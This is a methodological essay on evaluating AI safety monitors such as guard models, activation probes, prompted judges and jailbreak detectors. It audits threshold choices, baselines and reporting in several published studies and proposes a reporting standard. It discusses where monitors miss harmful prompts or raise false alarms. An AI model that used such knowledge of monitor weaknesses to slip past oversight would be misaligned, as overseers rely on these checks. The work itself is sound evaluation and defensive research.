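The spread a paper should report depends on its claim. Gao keeps each threshold fixed and resamples whole test cases 5,000 times, which suits a claim about one particular threshold. A paper claiming that one method is better than another should also include the uncertainty in the threshold, because anyone who adopts the method will calibrate it on different data.

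Resampling works badly when the threshold is the highest or second-highest benign score. About 63% of resampled sets contain the original highest score, so a threshold placed there usually doesn't move, and it can never move up. The Beta distribution still gives the correct range for the FPR, but a reliable range for recall requires more benign texts.

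## Tuning the baselines as carefully as the new method

Papers usually compare a new monitor with older ones, and the comparison can mislead even when every figure is correct. The researchers may tune the new monitor's threshold but leave the older one's at 0.5, or compare a continuous score with a yes-or-no answer. They may train a hundred versions of their own monitor but try only one version of the older one, which gives theirs more chances of a lucky result. They may train the new monitor on texts like those in the test set when the older one had no such training. Or they may copy the older monitor's figures from a paper that used a different operating point, like the 0.38% refusal rate that made Anthropic's newer classifiers look much better than the older ones.

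An invented comparison on 100 harmful and 100 benign texts shows how much the threshold alone can do.

| Monitor | Threshold | Harmful texts caught | Benign texts flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New, tuned | 0.35 | 86 | 12 | 0.87 |
| Old, default | 0.50 | 58 | 2 | 0.78 |
| Old, tuned | 0.15 | 90 | 14 | 0.88 |

At its default threshold of 0.5, the old monitor trails the new one by nine points. It gives most texts low scores, so 0.5 is a strict threshold for it, and at 0.15 it leads by one point. A one-point difference on 200 texts could easily be chance, so it is fair to conclude that the two monitors are about equally good. Both tuned thresholds should come from the same calibration set.

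Researchers can also avoid default thresholds by comparing how well monitors rank examples. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui et al., 2025) tested 20 models on prompts and replies in English and seven Southeast Asian languages. Its main metric is the area under the precision–recall curve, which it calculated for both guard and general-purpose models from the probabilities they gave to "safe" and "unsafe". On general English prompts, GPT-4o scored 0.949 and Llama Guard 3 8B scored 0.939. The guard model ShieldGemma 9B scored 0.860, below the smaller general-purpose Gemma 3 4B at 0.895. So specialised guard models had no clear advantage once every model got a continuous score.

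Some commercial filters return only a level such as low, medium or high. Tasawong and colleagues converted these levels to numbers, but a filter with three levels has few possible thresholds, so the comparison still puts it at a disadvantage.

### Continuous scores against yes-or-no answers

Suppose a monitor's benign and harmful scores are normally distributed with means two standard deviations apart. Its AUROC is 0.921. If we keep only its yes-or-no decisions, the ROC curve has a single point, joined to the corners by straight lines, and the area under it equals the balanced accuracy at that point. This area is 0.841 if the threshold maximizes balanced accuracy and 0.68 if the threshold gives an FPR of 1%. Comparing the AUROC computed from scores with the one computed from decisions would therefore show a gap of 8 to 24 points, even though the monitor is the same.

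The FPR at 95% recall penalizes yes-or-no answers even more. If a monitor answers "yes" to fewer than 95% of harmful texts, it can reach 95% recall only by flagging everything, which makes its FPR 100%. *Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) shows this with Llama Guard 3 1B. The paper introduces a method that learns what safe prompts look like and flags prompts that differ. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, Llama Guard's FPR at 95% recall was 100% with yes-or-no answers and 36% with scores from its logits. The better of two versions of the new method had an FPR of 58.5%, so whether it beats Llama Guard depends on how Llama Guard is scored.

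The logit version of Llama Guard may differ from the yes-or-no version in more than its scoring. If a threshold on a score reproduces a set of yes-or-no decisions, the score's AUROC must be at least the TPR minus the FPR of those decisions. On MaliciousInstruct, another set of harmful requests, the yes-or-no version's AUROC of 0.851 means its TPR minus its FPR is 0.70, but the logit version's AUROC is only 0.579. No threshold on the logit score can reproduce the yes-or-no decisions, so perhaps the prompt changed as well.

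*ShieldGemma* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) presents Google's family of guard models. Its results table has a single column that lists "optimal F1", meaning F1 at the oracle threshold, for models that provide probabilities, and ordinary F1 for models that only answer yes or no. The paper's headline lead of 4.3 points over the guard model WildGuard therefore compares ShieldGemma's optimal F1 with WildGuard's ordinary F1. On two outside datasets, ShieldGemma 9B has optimal F1s of 0.821 and 0.694, and WildGuard has F1s of 0.721 and 0.708. WildGuard is ahead on the second dataset even without a tuned threshold. The lead of 10.8 points over the first Llama Guard is better evidence, because it compares areas under precision–recall curves.

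### Copied figures

For the outside datasets, Zeng and colleagues took the older models' results from earlier papers. At least one of these results is listed as an optimal F1 but can't be one. For OpenAI's moderation service on ToxicChat, a set of user prompts, the table lists an F1 of 0.254 and an area under the precision–recall curve of 0.588. Any set of scores with that area would have a higher optimal F1.

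To see why, suppose a monitor's F1 is at most f at every threshold. Its precision at recall r can then be at most f × r / (2r − f), for r above f/2, and never more than 1. Adding up the highest allowed precision over all levels of recall gives

area ≤ f + (f²/2) × ln((2 − f)/f)

If the service's best F1 on ToxicChat were 0.254, the area under its precision-recall curve couldn't exceed 0.32. The reported area is 0.588, which requires a best F1 of at least 0.46. The 0.254 score therefore probably comes from the service's default threshold or from a different version of the service. ShieldGemma 9B appears to lead the service by 44 points of F1, but at least 20 of those points would disappear if both scores were measured at their best thresholds.

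Readers can apply this check to any table that reports both measures, but it only catches large discrepancies. The other pairs in the ShieldGemma table pass it.

### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

Kramár and colleagues compared their cyber-misuse probes with three prompted Gemini models. They tuned the probes far more than the prompted models, but they reported enough detail for readers to estimate how much this affected the results.

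The main measure is a weighted average of the error rates on nine test datasets:

weighted error = Σ (weight × error rate) / Σ weights

The weight is 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks, and 2 for false alarms on benign security questions that resemble attacks. One percentage point of false alarms on ordinary traffic therefore counts as much as ten percentage points of missed attacks.

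For each probe, the team chose the threshold with the lowest weighted error on validation data that they had deliberately made different from the test data. The ordinary test prompts are all about coding, for example, and none of the ordinary validation prompts are. Their overview of the data lists only short prompts for validation, but the test data include conversations of several turns and prompts of nearly a million tokens. The reported errors therefore include the effect of misplaced thresholds, which can be large. For example, one probe flagged 82% of the long benign prompts.

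The team also trained every probe with 100 random seeds and kept the one with the lowest validation error. Each prompted model had one fixed prompt, answered yes or no, and had no threshold to adjust. The table gives the test errors under the final weights and under an earlier version that gave missed attacks a weight of 1. The selected probe, which the team used for further experiments, averages over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest average.

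| Monitor | Test error, misses weighted 5 | Test error, misses weighted 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 2.04% | 1.32% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 2.21% | 0.94% |
| Selected probe | 2.64% | 0.88% |
| Attention probe | 3.53% | 0.94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, prompted | 3.71% | 1.78% |
| Linear probe | 6.18% | 1.63% |

With the final weights, Flash and Pro beat every probe trained on the same short data, as well as a probe trained on long prompts, which had an error of 2.38%. The paper's text says that one probe beats all the language models, but that probe's error is 2.50%. With the earlier weights, the selected probe beats all three prompted models, and only a larger version of the same probe does better, with an error of 0.87%.

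Flash made the same decisions in both columns. The selected probe got a new threshold and a new seed, which cut its false alarms on short ordinary prompts from 0.7% to 0.21% and raised its misses on short attacks from 8.6% to 16.7%. Unlike the probe, a yes-or-no monitor has no threshold to adjust when the weights change. Kramár and colleagues say they raised the weight because the probes were missing too many attacks. The change hurt their own method relative to Flash, so they are unlikely to have chosen the weights to make the probes look good.

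The published test errors are hard to reproduce, probably because the team grouped or weighted the datasets in some further way. Applying the stated weights to the nine error rates in the main table gives about 3.1% for Flash and 4.2% for the selected probe. Flash has the lower error in both the published results and this calculation.

Choosing among 100 seeds barely helped the selected probe, whose test error was 2.7% with the median seed and 2.6% with the chosen one. Across all architectures, choosing a seed on validation data reduced the test error by an average of 0.8 points and a median of 0.3, and it made one linear probe slightly worse. Choosing on test data would have reduced the error much more. The attention probe's best seed had a test error of 1.8%, so a team that did this could have reported that even this older design beats Flash.

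The team tried to improve the prompted models by writing eight other prompts, but kept the original because none had both a lower FPR and a lower miss rate. They chose among probes by a less strict rule, the lowest weighted error. A prompt with a slightly lower FPR and a somewhat higher miss rate can have a lower weighted error, so applying that rule to the nine prompts might have improved Flash's result. The team also gave the prompted models no examples, but trained the probes on 3,175 labelled prompts.

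The error bars don't settle the comparison, because they measure different things for each kind of monitor. For a probe, the 95% interval shows how much the test error would vary if the team trained another 100 seeds and again kept the best. For a prompted model, it shows the uncertainty from having a limited number of test prompts. Most of the intervals in the team's chart of error against cost overlap. The team could test whether Flash beats the selected probe by resampling the test prompts, calculating both errors on each sample and looking at the spread of the difference.

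That chart also includes cascades, in which Flash classifies only the prompts where a probe's result is uncertain. Kramár and colleagues say they set the cascades' thresholds on validation data, but also that they swept the thresholds and plotted the test results. They defend the sweep by saying that it covered only one parameter. This is a reasonable defence against the concern that the cascades did well by chance, which is unlikely to have helped them much because most of the test sets have hundreds or thousands of prompts. However, sweeping on the test data also corrects any threshold that was badly placed, which matters here because the validation data are so different from the test data. The cascade therefore gets its best operating point, while Flash alone is left with its existing one.

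The team's main practical claim hardly depends on how the threshold was chosen. They estimate that a cascade achieves a lower error than Flash at about one fiftieth of the cost. A slightly unfair threshold could explain the lower error but not a fiftyfold saving.

An appendix gives a clearer case of an undertuned baseline. Kramár and colleagues' linear probe had a median AUROC of 0.81 on public datasets, while logistic regression, also a linear method, had reached 0.94 in an earlier study. They attribute the difference to training settings they had tuned for much larger probes, and they used the earlier result as their baseline instead. The linear probe in the table above may have the same problem, so its 6.18% error could exaggerate the new designs' improvement.

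### Test sets that favour one method

A monitor has an advantage if it has learned from texts that resemble the test set. Ganguly and colleagues took their safe test prompts from a held-out part of the same instruction collections that supplied their method's examples of safe text. Llama Guard and the other guard models did not learn from these collections. Several of the harmful test sets consist of social media posts and web comments, so a method could do well just by recognising the style of the instruction collections.

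The results partly fit this explanation. The new method has an FPR of only 2% to 4% at 95% recall on three datasets of hateful posts, but it does much worse on HarmBench, where harmful requests are written as ordinary instructions. But its FPR was also only 4.4% on an attack that disguises harmful requests as a student's questions. A fairer test would use safe prompts from sources that weren't used to develop any of the methods.

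Comparing a new method with a weaker baseline also exaggerates its lead. Ganguly and colleagues report a false positive rate of 3.5% on one hate-speech dataset, compared with 61.7% for what they call the best baseline. But their table lists two baselines with lower rates than that, PolyGuard at 22.2% and Google's Perspective API at 10.7%. The new method's rate is about a third of Perspective API's, rather than the eighteenth implied by their comparison.

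A baseline that ignores the monitored model can show that a test set is too easy. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) compares 22 ways of detecting hallucinations on six datasets. In four of these, the prompt contains both a correct and a hallucinated answer. The paper's text baseline measures how many words the two answers share, giving more weight to rarer words. It had an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval, 0.89 on legal questions, 0.71 on medical questions and 0.69 on TruthfulQA. On the two datasets where a model wrote its answers freely, the baseline was no better than chance.

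Hussain and Kantarcioglu mark a result as suspect if its AUROC is within 0.05 of the text baseline's on the same dataset. This is a useful warning, but two methods can have the same AUROC for different reasons. A more direct test would be to check whether a detector still works on the pairs that the text baseline gets wrong. The text baseline also needs the correct answer, which no deployed monitor would have. A fairer baseline would be a word-frequency classifier that sees only the answer under review and learns from the same labels as the probes.

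Hussain and Kantarcioglu's new probe had an AUROC of 0.915 on HaluBench, one of the two datasets with freely written answers, and SAPLMA, a probe published in 2023, had 0.911. Methods that use no labels were near chance. The two probes had learned from labelled answers in the same dataset, so their lead over those methods reflects both the similar training data and the quality of the probes. On RAGTruth, the other dataset with freely written answers, all 22 methods scored between 0.43 and 0.57. Hussain and Kantarcioglu kept a fifth of each dataset for testing, which leaves about 100 RAGTruth answers, 31 of them in the rarer class. On a set that small, the AUROC of a useless detector has a standard deviation of about 0.06, so the test could miss a detector with some ability.

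Familiar test data can also make extra training look more useful than it is. *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, August 2026), an Anthropic blog study, found that fine-tuned Gemma 3 lie detectors did much worse on new lie types than on familiar ones. On familiar types, the fine-tuned detectors had an AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.60 for prompted ones. On new types, they were barely better than prompted ones.

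The prompted baseline's performance depended on the prompt's wording. Hopkins and colleagues tried four prompts, which asked either "Did you lie?" or whether the AI in a transcript had lied, with or without a detailed definition of lying. Without fine-tuning, the AUROC of Gemma 3 27B ranged from 0.46 to 0.80 depending on the prompt and the type of lie. Asking about the AI in the transcript generally worked better, so a team that tried only "Did you lie?" would have underestimated how well prompting can detect lies.

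A larger prompted model, Qwen3-235B, reached 0.98 to 0.99. These scores may slightly overstate how well prompting works, because GPT-5 made the final decisions about which answers were lies, and large models may agree with each other even when they are wrong. Still, the result suggests that a paper on a new lie detector should include a strong prompted model among its baselines.

### Systems that give only a verdict

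Someone who compares commercial filters often can't obtain scores at all. Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026), in *BELLS-O*, tested 33 monitors from 17 developers, including small guard models and prompted general-purpose models. For each, they report one detection rate (TPR) and one FPR. These are some of their results on jailbreaks, where the benign texts are harmless requests written in the style of an attack:

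| Monitor | Detection rate | FPR | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lakera Guard | 95.3% | 81.9% | 0.57 |
| GPT-5.2, prompted | 90.5% | 15.9% | 0.87 |
| GPT-5.4, prompted | 86.4% | 12.5% | 0.87 |
| PIGuard | 72.7% | 58.5% | 0.57 |

The paper's leaderboard sorts monitors by detection rate, which puts Lakera Guard first, but a monitor that flagged every text would rank higher. Waibl and colleagues point out Lakera Guard's high false positive rate and conclude that none of the dedicated jailbreak detectors offers a usable trade-off.

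One operating point per classifier is sometimes enough to show which is better at a given FPR, because raising a threshold never increases the detection rate. PIGuard catches 72.7% of jailbreaks at an FPR of 58.5%. It would need a higher threshold to reach GPT-5.2's FPR of 15.9%, and would then catch no more than 72.7%, whereas GPT-5.2 catches 90.5%.

The same argument doesn't work for comparing GPT-5.2 with Lakera Guard. At an FPR of 15.9%, a stricter Lakera Guard might catch anywhere from about 18% to 95.3%. An operator could guarantee the lower figure by ignoring four in five of its alarms at random. The published points show that Lakera Guard's default setting is unsuitable for these texts, but they don't show that it ranks the texts poorly.

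Waibl and colleagues show how much the setting matters for a few systems. The guard model Qwen3Guard labels texts as safe, controversial or unsafe. The 8B version detects 94.9% of harmful prompts and ranks first of 24 systems on that test if "controversial" counts as harmful, but it detects 82.3% and would rank 17th if "controversial" counts as safe.

Using the same prompt for every general-purpose model doesn't guarantee equal treatment. Waibl and colleagues tried two longer prompts on four models before giving all the general-purpose models they tested the same short one.

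| Model | Accuracy, short prompt | Accuracy, longer prompt | Accuracy, longer prompt with list of harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 93.9% | 86.1% | 89.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.5% | 84.5% | 84.5% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 94.5% | 96.4% | 93.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95.5% | 91.8% | 93.6% |

GPT-5.2 leads Claude Sonnet 4.6 by 19.4 points with the short prompt and by 1.6 points with the longer one. With each model's best prompt, the lead is 9.4 points. Waibl and colleagues acknowledge that their results understate what Sonnet can do. The short prompt seems to act like a strict threshold for Sonnet, which raised no false alarms in the main harmful-prompt test but detected only 74.0% of harmful prompts.

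ShieldGemma 2B had the lowest detection rate on harmful prompts, 18.3%, also with no false alarms. It normally flags a prompt when the score is above 0.5, so a lower threshold might catch far more. Tasawong and colleagues measured an area under the precision–recall curve of 0.83 for the same model on a balanced set of English prompts. A detector that caught 18.3% of harmful texts without false alarms and scored the rest at random would get 0.66. This suggests that a lower threshold would catch more harmful prompts, but the comparison isn't conclusive because the two test sets differ.

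Another possibility is that ShieldGemma received incomplete instructions. It judges one policy at a time, so its developers ask about each policy and take the highest score. In BELLS-O, it detected 58% of prompts about weapons of mass destruction and 52% about physical harm, but only 4% of sexual content and 3% of hate speech, although it has policies for both. We would expect this pattern if it had been asked only about dangerous content.

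Waibl and colleagues also found that their test set favoured one family of models. A small Mistral model detected about 97% of the harmful prompts, many of which another Mistral model had written. When they paraphrased those prompts with an unrelated model, its detection rate fell to 94%, while no other monitor's result changed much.

### Getting scores from a prompted judge

If an API gives token probabilities, a researcher can use the formula for guard models to calculate a score from the probabilities of the two verdicts. They should first add up the probabilities of different spellings of the same verdict, such as "Yes" and "yes". If the judge reasons before giving its verdict, they should let it finish and then read the probabilities at the verdict. Asking the judge for a rating from 1 to 100 is easier but usually gives many tied scores.

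Some APIs don't return these probabilities, in which case the researcher can run the judge ten times with some randomness and use the share of "harmful" verdicts as the score. This takes ten times the computation and gives only eleven possible scores. If 3% of benign texts get ten "harmful" verdicts out of ten, the only threshold that brings the FPR to 1% or lower is one that flags nothing.

A researcher can also get a range of operating points by writing several prompts, from lenient to strict, and measuring each one's TPR and FPR. Kramár and colleagues got such a range from the nine prompts they tried. The researcher can then use the calibration data to choose the prompt that best meets the target.

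### An equal-treatment procedure

1. Decide what the user will have. If they will have labelled texts from their own traffic, every method should get the same calibration texts. If they won't, no method should use such texts, including the new one. A default threshold is a fair choice for a user who can't tune anything, but then the new monitor needs a threshold fixed in advance as well.

2. Give every method a similar number of attempts and the same rule for choosing among them. If the new probe gets 20 seeds and the team keeps the one with the lowest weighted error on calibration data, the judge should get about 20 prompts and the same rule. If that is too expensive, the team can report the probe's median seed beside its best one.

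3. Offer the training data to the baselines. A guard model can be fine-tuned on them, and a prompted judge can see some of them as examples. The team should also train a simple text classifier on the same data, to check whether the new method finds anything that word frequencies don't. Results for the baselines as released are still worth reporting, under a separate label.

4. Set every threshold on the same benign calibration texts for the same target, such as an FPR of 1%, and report the FPR that each monitor produces on the test set.

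5. If a baseline gives only verdicts, match the new monitor to it. Suppose a judge flags 3% of the benign calibration texts. The team sets the new monitor's threshold at the 97th percentile of its own scores on those texts, then compares recall on the test set. Comparing the judge's single point with the best point on the new monitor's curve would give the new monitor an advantage.

6. Count missing answers the way the deployed system would treat them. In BELLS-O, gpt-oss-20b gave a verdict on an average of only 1,124 of 1,400 prompts, and Waibl and colleagues left the others out. If a deployed system let unanswered prompts through, every harmful one would be a miss.

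7. Run all the methods on the same texts and compare them text by text. Suppose the new monitor is right and the old one wrong on 30 texts, and the reverse is true on 14. If the two were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about 2% of the time. McNemar's test, which Waibl and colleagues use, does this calculation. It ignores the texts on which both monitors are right or both are wrong, so it can detect a difference that two separate confidence intervals would hide.

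## Writing the results section, and auditing someone else's

If a paper leaves out the threshold or the false-positive rate, nobody can check its result, even if the team tuned every baseline as carefully as its own monitor. Most of the facts that papers omit take only a sentence each to report. The table lists them as a proposed reporting standard.

| What to report | Why | Status |
|---|---|---|
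| What an alarm sets off, and whether it covers a prompt, a reply or a conversation | A block and a second check tolerate very different FPRs | Minimum |
| Expected base rate, as a range, and target FPR | Readers need both to work out precision and workload | Minimum |
| Source, size and unit of the calibration set | These determine which traffic the threshold fits, and how closely | Minimum |
| The threshold, the rule that produced it and the date the team froze it | Others can reuse the rule, and the date rules out test-set tuning | Minimum |
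| TPR and FPR at that threshold on each dataset, with counts and 95% intervals | An average can hide a source with many false alarms | Minimum |
| The oracle figure beside them, labelled | The difference shows what recalibration could change | Desirable |
| A ROC curve with a logarithmic FPR axis | Operators use the low FPRs that an ordinary plot squeezes together | Desirable |
| Number of configurations tried, and the data that decided between them | The best of many attempts is partly luck | Minimum |
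| A table of how the team tuned each baseline | An untuned baseline looks like a weak one | Minimum |
| The score and label of every test text | Readers can recalculate the results at their own threshold | Desirable |

The team already has the facts for all seven minimum items, so reporting them takes a paragraph and two small tables. The oracle figure is optional, but a paper that includes one has to label it.

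A requirement without a numerical target rules out almost nothing. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer's framework that calls for monitors with "a high recall rate" but sets no number, so a monitor that flags everything would qualify.

Reporting a target FPR without the achieved FPR can mislead just as badly. In *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026), a study of guardrails that compare texts by similarity, the calibrated threshold flagged none of 192 legitimate replies from either of two models. On new task templates and source formats, it flagged 15 of 192 replies from one model (7.8%) and 69 of 192 from the other (35.9%). The calibration result alone would have suggested that the monitor raised no false alarms. The stricter threshold cut the first model's detections from 11 of 19 to 1 of 19.

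*What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), on AI systems that check code for errors, follows good practice by reporting its auditor's recall of 30.0% (interval 20.0% to 40.7%) only alongside the corresponding FPR of 16.0% (10.1% to 22.3%).

The count of configurations should include random choices that don't look like tuning. In some jailbreak detectors, for example, a random seed determines which stored examples the detector compares prompts with. Tehabsim and colleagues found that the configured seeds gave AUROCs near the top of the range from other draws. They don't guess at the reason, and they recommend reporting results from several draws.

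A logarithmic FPR axis makes the low-FPR part of an ROC curve easier to read. On an ordinary plot 10 centimetres wide, all FPRs below 1% fit into one millimetre, but on a logarithmic axis from 0.01% to 100% they take up half the width. The curve should not extend below the FPR that one false alarm would produce, which is 0.01% for 10,000 benign texts.

### A model results section

In this invented example, a team builds a probe that screens prompts to a coding assistant. Any prompt it flags goes to a second classifier. The team expects between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 prompts to be harmful, and it targets an FPR of 1%, measured per prompt. It uses 10,000 benign prompts from March, one per user, to set the threshold, and freezes the threshold on 2 April, before scoring any test prompts. The baseline is a guard model.

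| Invented example | New probe | Guard model |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 3,000 labelled prompts | The same 3,000 prompts |
| Configurations tried | 24 (12 layers, 2 ways of combining token scores) | 24 (6 instructions, 4 learning rates) |
| Rule for choosing | Highest TPR at 1% FPR on validation prompts | The same |
| Threshold rule | 84th-highest of the 10,000 benign scores | The same |
| Frozen threshold | 0.71 | 0.38 |

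The Neyman–Pearson rule gives the rank of 84 at 95% confidence. The team then reports results on two test sets. "Ordinary" is April traffic with 400 harmful and 10,000 benign prompts. "Security" has 200 harmful prompts and 2,000 benign questions about computer security.

| Invented results | TPR at frozen threshold | FPR at frozen threshold | Precision if 1 in 1,000 is harmful | Oracle: TPR with threshold reset to 1% FPR on test labels |
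|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, ordinary | 75% (71–79%) | 0.9% (0.7–1.1%) | 7.7% | 76% |
| Guard model, ordinary | 67% (62–71%) | 0.8% (0.7–1.0%) | 7.4% | 69% |
| Probe, security | 82% (76–87%) | 3.8% (3.0–4.7%) | 2.1% | 58% |
| Guard model, security | 65% (58–71%) | 1.1% (0.7–1.7%) | 5.6% | 64% |

On ordinary traffic, the threshold worked as intended, and the probe is better than the guard model. The probe catches 60 harmful prompts that the guard model misses, and misses 28 that the guard model catches. A split this uneven would be very unlikely if the two were equally good.

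For the security results, reporting only the probe's 82% against the guard model's 65% would be accurate but misleading, because the probe also flags more than three times as many benign questions. With both thresholds reset to an FPR of 1%, the guard model leads by 64% to 58%, but that lead is only 12 prompts and could be chance. A company whose users ask many security questions should therefore recalibrate before choosing, and the table shows why.

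### What existing guidelines cover

Medicine has had a reporting standard for this kind of study since 2003. *STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015) updated it to 30 items for studies of diagnostic tests. Under item 12a, researchers should define each cut-off and give the reason for it, "distinguishing pre-specified from exploratory". *STARD 2015 guidelines for reporting diagnostic accuracy studies* (Cohen, Korevaar and colleagues, 2016) explains that the item is there because oracle thresholds tend to inflate accuracy, especially in small studies.

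Several other items also apply directly to monitors. Item 3 covers the test's intended use, which matters because a test that rules out disease needs high sensitivity and one that confirms disease needs high specificity. Item 13b covers whether the people who decided each patient's true condition had seen the test result, which can bias their decision towards it. Item 15 covers results that are neither positive nor negative, and item 23 is the counts of hits, misses, false alarms and correct passes.

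STARD has no item for a target FPR, the number of configurations tried or the tuning of competing tests. A study can satisfy item 12a with an oracle threshold if it labels the threshold exploratory. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and Liu, 2025) adds 18 new or modified items, including some on dataset practices, evaluation of the AI test, and fairness. STARD-AI is for medical diagnosis, not for monitors that screen a stream of traffic.

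*Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) covers problems closer to those of AI monitors. It describes ten pitfalls, including thresholds calibrated on test data, missing or weak baselines, unsuitable metrics and neglect of the base rate. It recommends drawing ROC curves only up to an FPR that an operator could handle. Arp, Quiring and colleagues also checked 30 papers from leading security conferences and found at least three of the pitfalls in each.

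A shorter version, *Pitfalls in Machine Learning for Computer Security* (2024), gives the share of papers in which each pitfall was fully present: 10% for parameters or thresholds tuned on test data, 20% for inappropriate baselines and 33% for inappropriate metrics. The 10% is probably too low, because Arp and colleagues often couldn't tell how a team had tuned its system and marked those papers "unclear from text" instead of counting them. Their work is more a guide to running experiments than a reporting checklist. They decline to give general rules for choosing metrics, and they don't ask researchers to report the threshold itself or the number of attempts.

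For AI monitors specifically, the closest proposal is Gao's "Operational Validity Contract" from October 2026. It has eight fields that researchers fill in before testing:

- the target, such as a future action or a property of the input
- the information available to a monitor that can't read activations
- the identity of each case, so that related texts stay in the same part of the data
- the moment when the monitor gives its score
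- the unit that counts as one alarm
- the baseline, with the data and computation it may use
- the calibration data and the threshold rule
- the costs, including review

Gao then sorts results into three levels. At the lowest level, a probe can extract relevant information from a model's activations. At the middle level, it predicts better than a competitive baseline with access to the same visible history. It supports a working alarm only at the top level, which requires a frozen threshold, measured error rates and enough positive cases. None of the paper's four monitoring tasks reached that level.

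The contract is stricter than the proposed standard about what counts as one case and what information the baseline may use. But it has no fields for the base rate or the number of configurations. Gao acknowledges that the experiments don't measure the costs of human review or blocking. The paper's saved scores let others recalculate the results without rerunning the models, which is the purpose of the last item in the standard.

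Two reporting formats with similar names cover AI evaluation in general. Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues designed *EvalCards* (2025) to promote reproducibility, accessibility and accountability. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) draws on 52 papers and 12 interviews. Neither is specific to monitors, so a team could use either for the overall evaluation and add the items on thresholds.

A published checklist doesn't change much by itself. Bossuyt and colleagues report that after the 2003 version of STARD, papers reported an average of only 1.4 more items. Enforcement may work better. *Has the quality of reporting improved since it became mandatory* compares articles in *Radiology* from before and after the journal required STARD. The share that stated objectives and hypotheses rose from 12 of 39 in 2015 to 16 of 27 in 2019. The samples are small and other things may have changed in those four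 years, but conferences that publish work on monitors could try the same rule.

### Auditing an abstract

Suppose an abstract contains this invented sentence: "Our misuse monitor achieves an F1 of 0.91, compared with 0.78 for the best existing guard model, on 500 harmful and 500 benign prompts."

On a balanced test set, F1 and FPR together determine TPR:

TPR = F1 × (1 + FPR) / (2 − F1)

The abstract doesn't give the FPR, so many operating points fit each F1. The table shows some of them, with the precision each would have if 1 prompt in 1,000 were harmful.

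| Monitor | TPR | FPR | Precision at 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New, F1 of 0.91 | 84% | 0.2% | 30% |
| New, F1 of 0.91 | 92% | 10% | 0.9% |
| New, F1 of 0.91 | 99% | 19% | 0.5% |
| Old, F1 of 0.78 | 65% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
| Old, F1 of 0.78 | 90% | 41% | 0.2% |

With the figures in the second row, the new monitor would raise 92 correct alarms and 9,990 false ones among 100,000 prompts, 100 of them harmful. Its F1 on that traffic would be 0.02. If the old monitor ran at the operating point in the fourth row, its precision would be four times that of the new one.

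A high F1 can hide a high FPR in real comparisons too. In *REALIS* (2026), a benchmark for detecting AI-generated images, one detector ranks second by F1 on the hardest images even though it flags 59% of the real ones as AI-generated.

Chance is unlikely to explain the gap between 0.91 and 0.78. With TPR at 92% and FPR at 10%, the 95% interval for the new monitor's F1 is about 0.89 to 0.93. A threshold search on 500 texts per class would typically add at most about two points of balanced accuracy.

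But the choice of thresholds could explain all of it. Suppose the new monitor's scores are normally distributed, with the same spread for harmful and benign prompts. If its TPR is 92% at an FPR of 10%, then at an FPR of 1% its TPR is 64% and its F1 is 0.78. So the abstract would be equally true if the "new" and "old" monitors were the same monitor at two thresholds. The threshold with the lower F1 would also have the higher precision, 6% instead of 0.9%.

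A reader of the abstract still can't know whether the new monitor ranks prompts better, how it does at a low FPR or whether its threshold would hold on other traffic. These questions to the authors would settle most of that:

1. How many of the 500 benign prompts did each monitor flag? With the formula above, the answer also gives each TPR.
2. Which data set each threshold, and did the old monitor keep its default?
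3. What is each monitor's TPR at an FPR of 1%? That allows five false alarms on this test set.
4. Where did the benign prompts come from, and how many are variants of one another?
5. How many versions of each monitor did the team try, and what data did it use to choose?
6. Did the old monitor learn from the same training data?
7. Who labelled the prompts, and had they seen either monitor's scores?
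8. Can the team share the 1,000 labels and both sets of scores?

An author with time to answer only one of these questions should answer the last. With the scores, readers can answer the first and third questions themselves and compare the monitors at any threshold the data supports.

The second question can be hard to answer even when a paper is careful. Goehausen and Sousa criticise undisclosed operating points and report intervals for every headline figure. But one part of their paper says they searched for the global threshold on the out-of-fold predictions, which they also used to compute their results. Another part says the threshold came from separate validation data. If the first account is right, the headline F1 uses an oracle threshold. The inconsistency matters little here, because with about 12,000 prompts, overfitting the threshold would add well under a point to F1.

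They are more open about their comparisons with competitors. To match a competitor's published FPR, they choose a threshold on the same texts they then score. They call this double-dipping and say it slightly overstates their F1.

### Objections to a reporting standard

One objection is that users weigh missed attacks, false alarms, price and delay differently, so no single operating point suits them all. Waibl and colleagues found that general-purpose language models detected more jailbreaks than specialised filters, with fewer false alarms, but at 10 to 50 times the price and with 5 to 10 times the delay. A bank and a free chat service could reasonably choose differently. The standard allows for this, since teams choose the target they state, and readers can use the ROC curve and released scores to move to their own. The objection does hold for leaderboards, because a ranking by TPR at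 1% FPR applies only to people who want an FPR of 1%.

Academics can also object that they have no real traffic to calibrate on. An FPR measured on public data is only a rough guide to the FPR on a company's service, and academics shouldn't present it as more than that. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) sets each monitor's threshold to flag 1% of 10,000 user messages from WildChat, but the same thresholds flag 2.0% to 3.6% of messages from LMSYS-Chat-1M, another public collection of chatbot conversations.

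Comparisons can hold up better than absolute rates when the data changes. After recalibration on LMSYS-Chat-1M, every monitor in that study still caught a larger share of the harmful requests that the model refused than of those it answered, which was the main finding. A team without private traffic can calibrate on one public source, report the FPR on a second and name both. A developer could also run an outside team's monitor on its own traffic and publish only the flag rate, which would reveal nothing about individual users.

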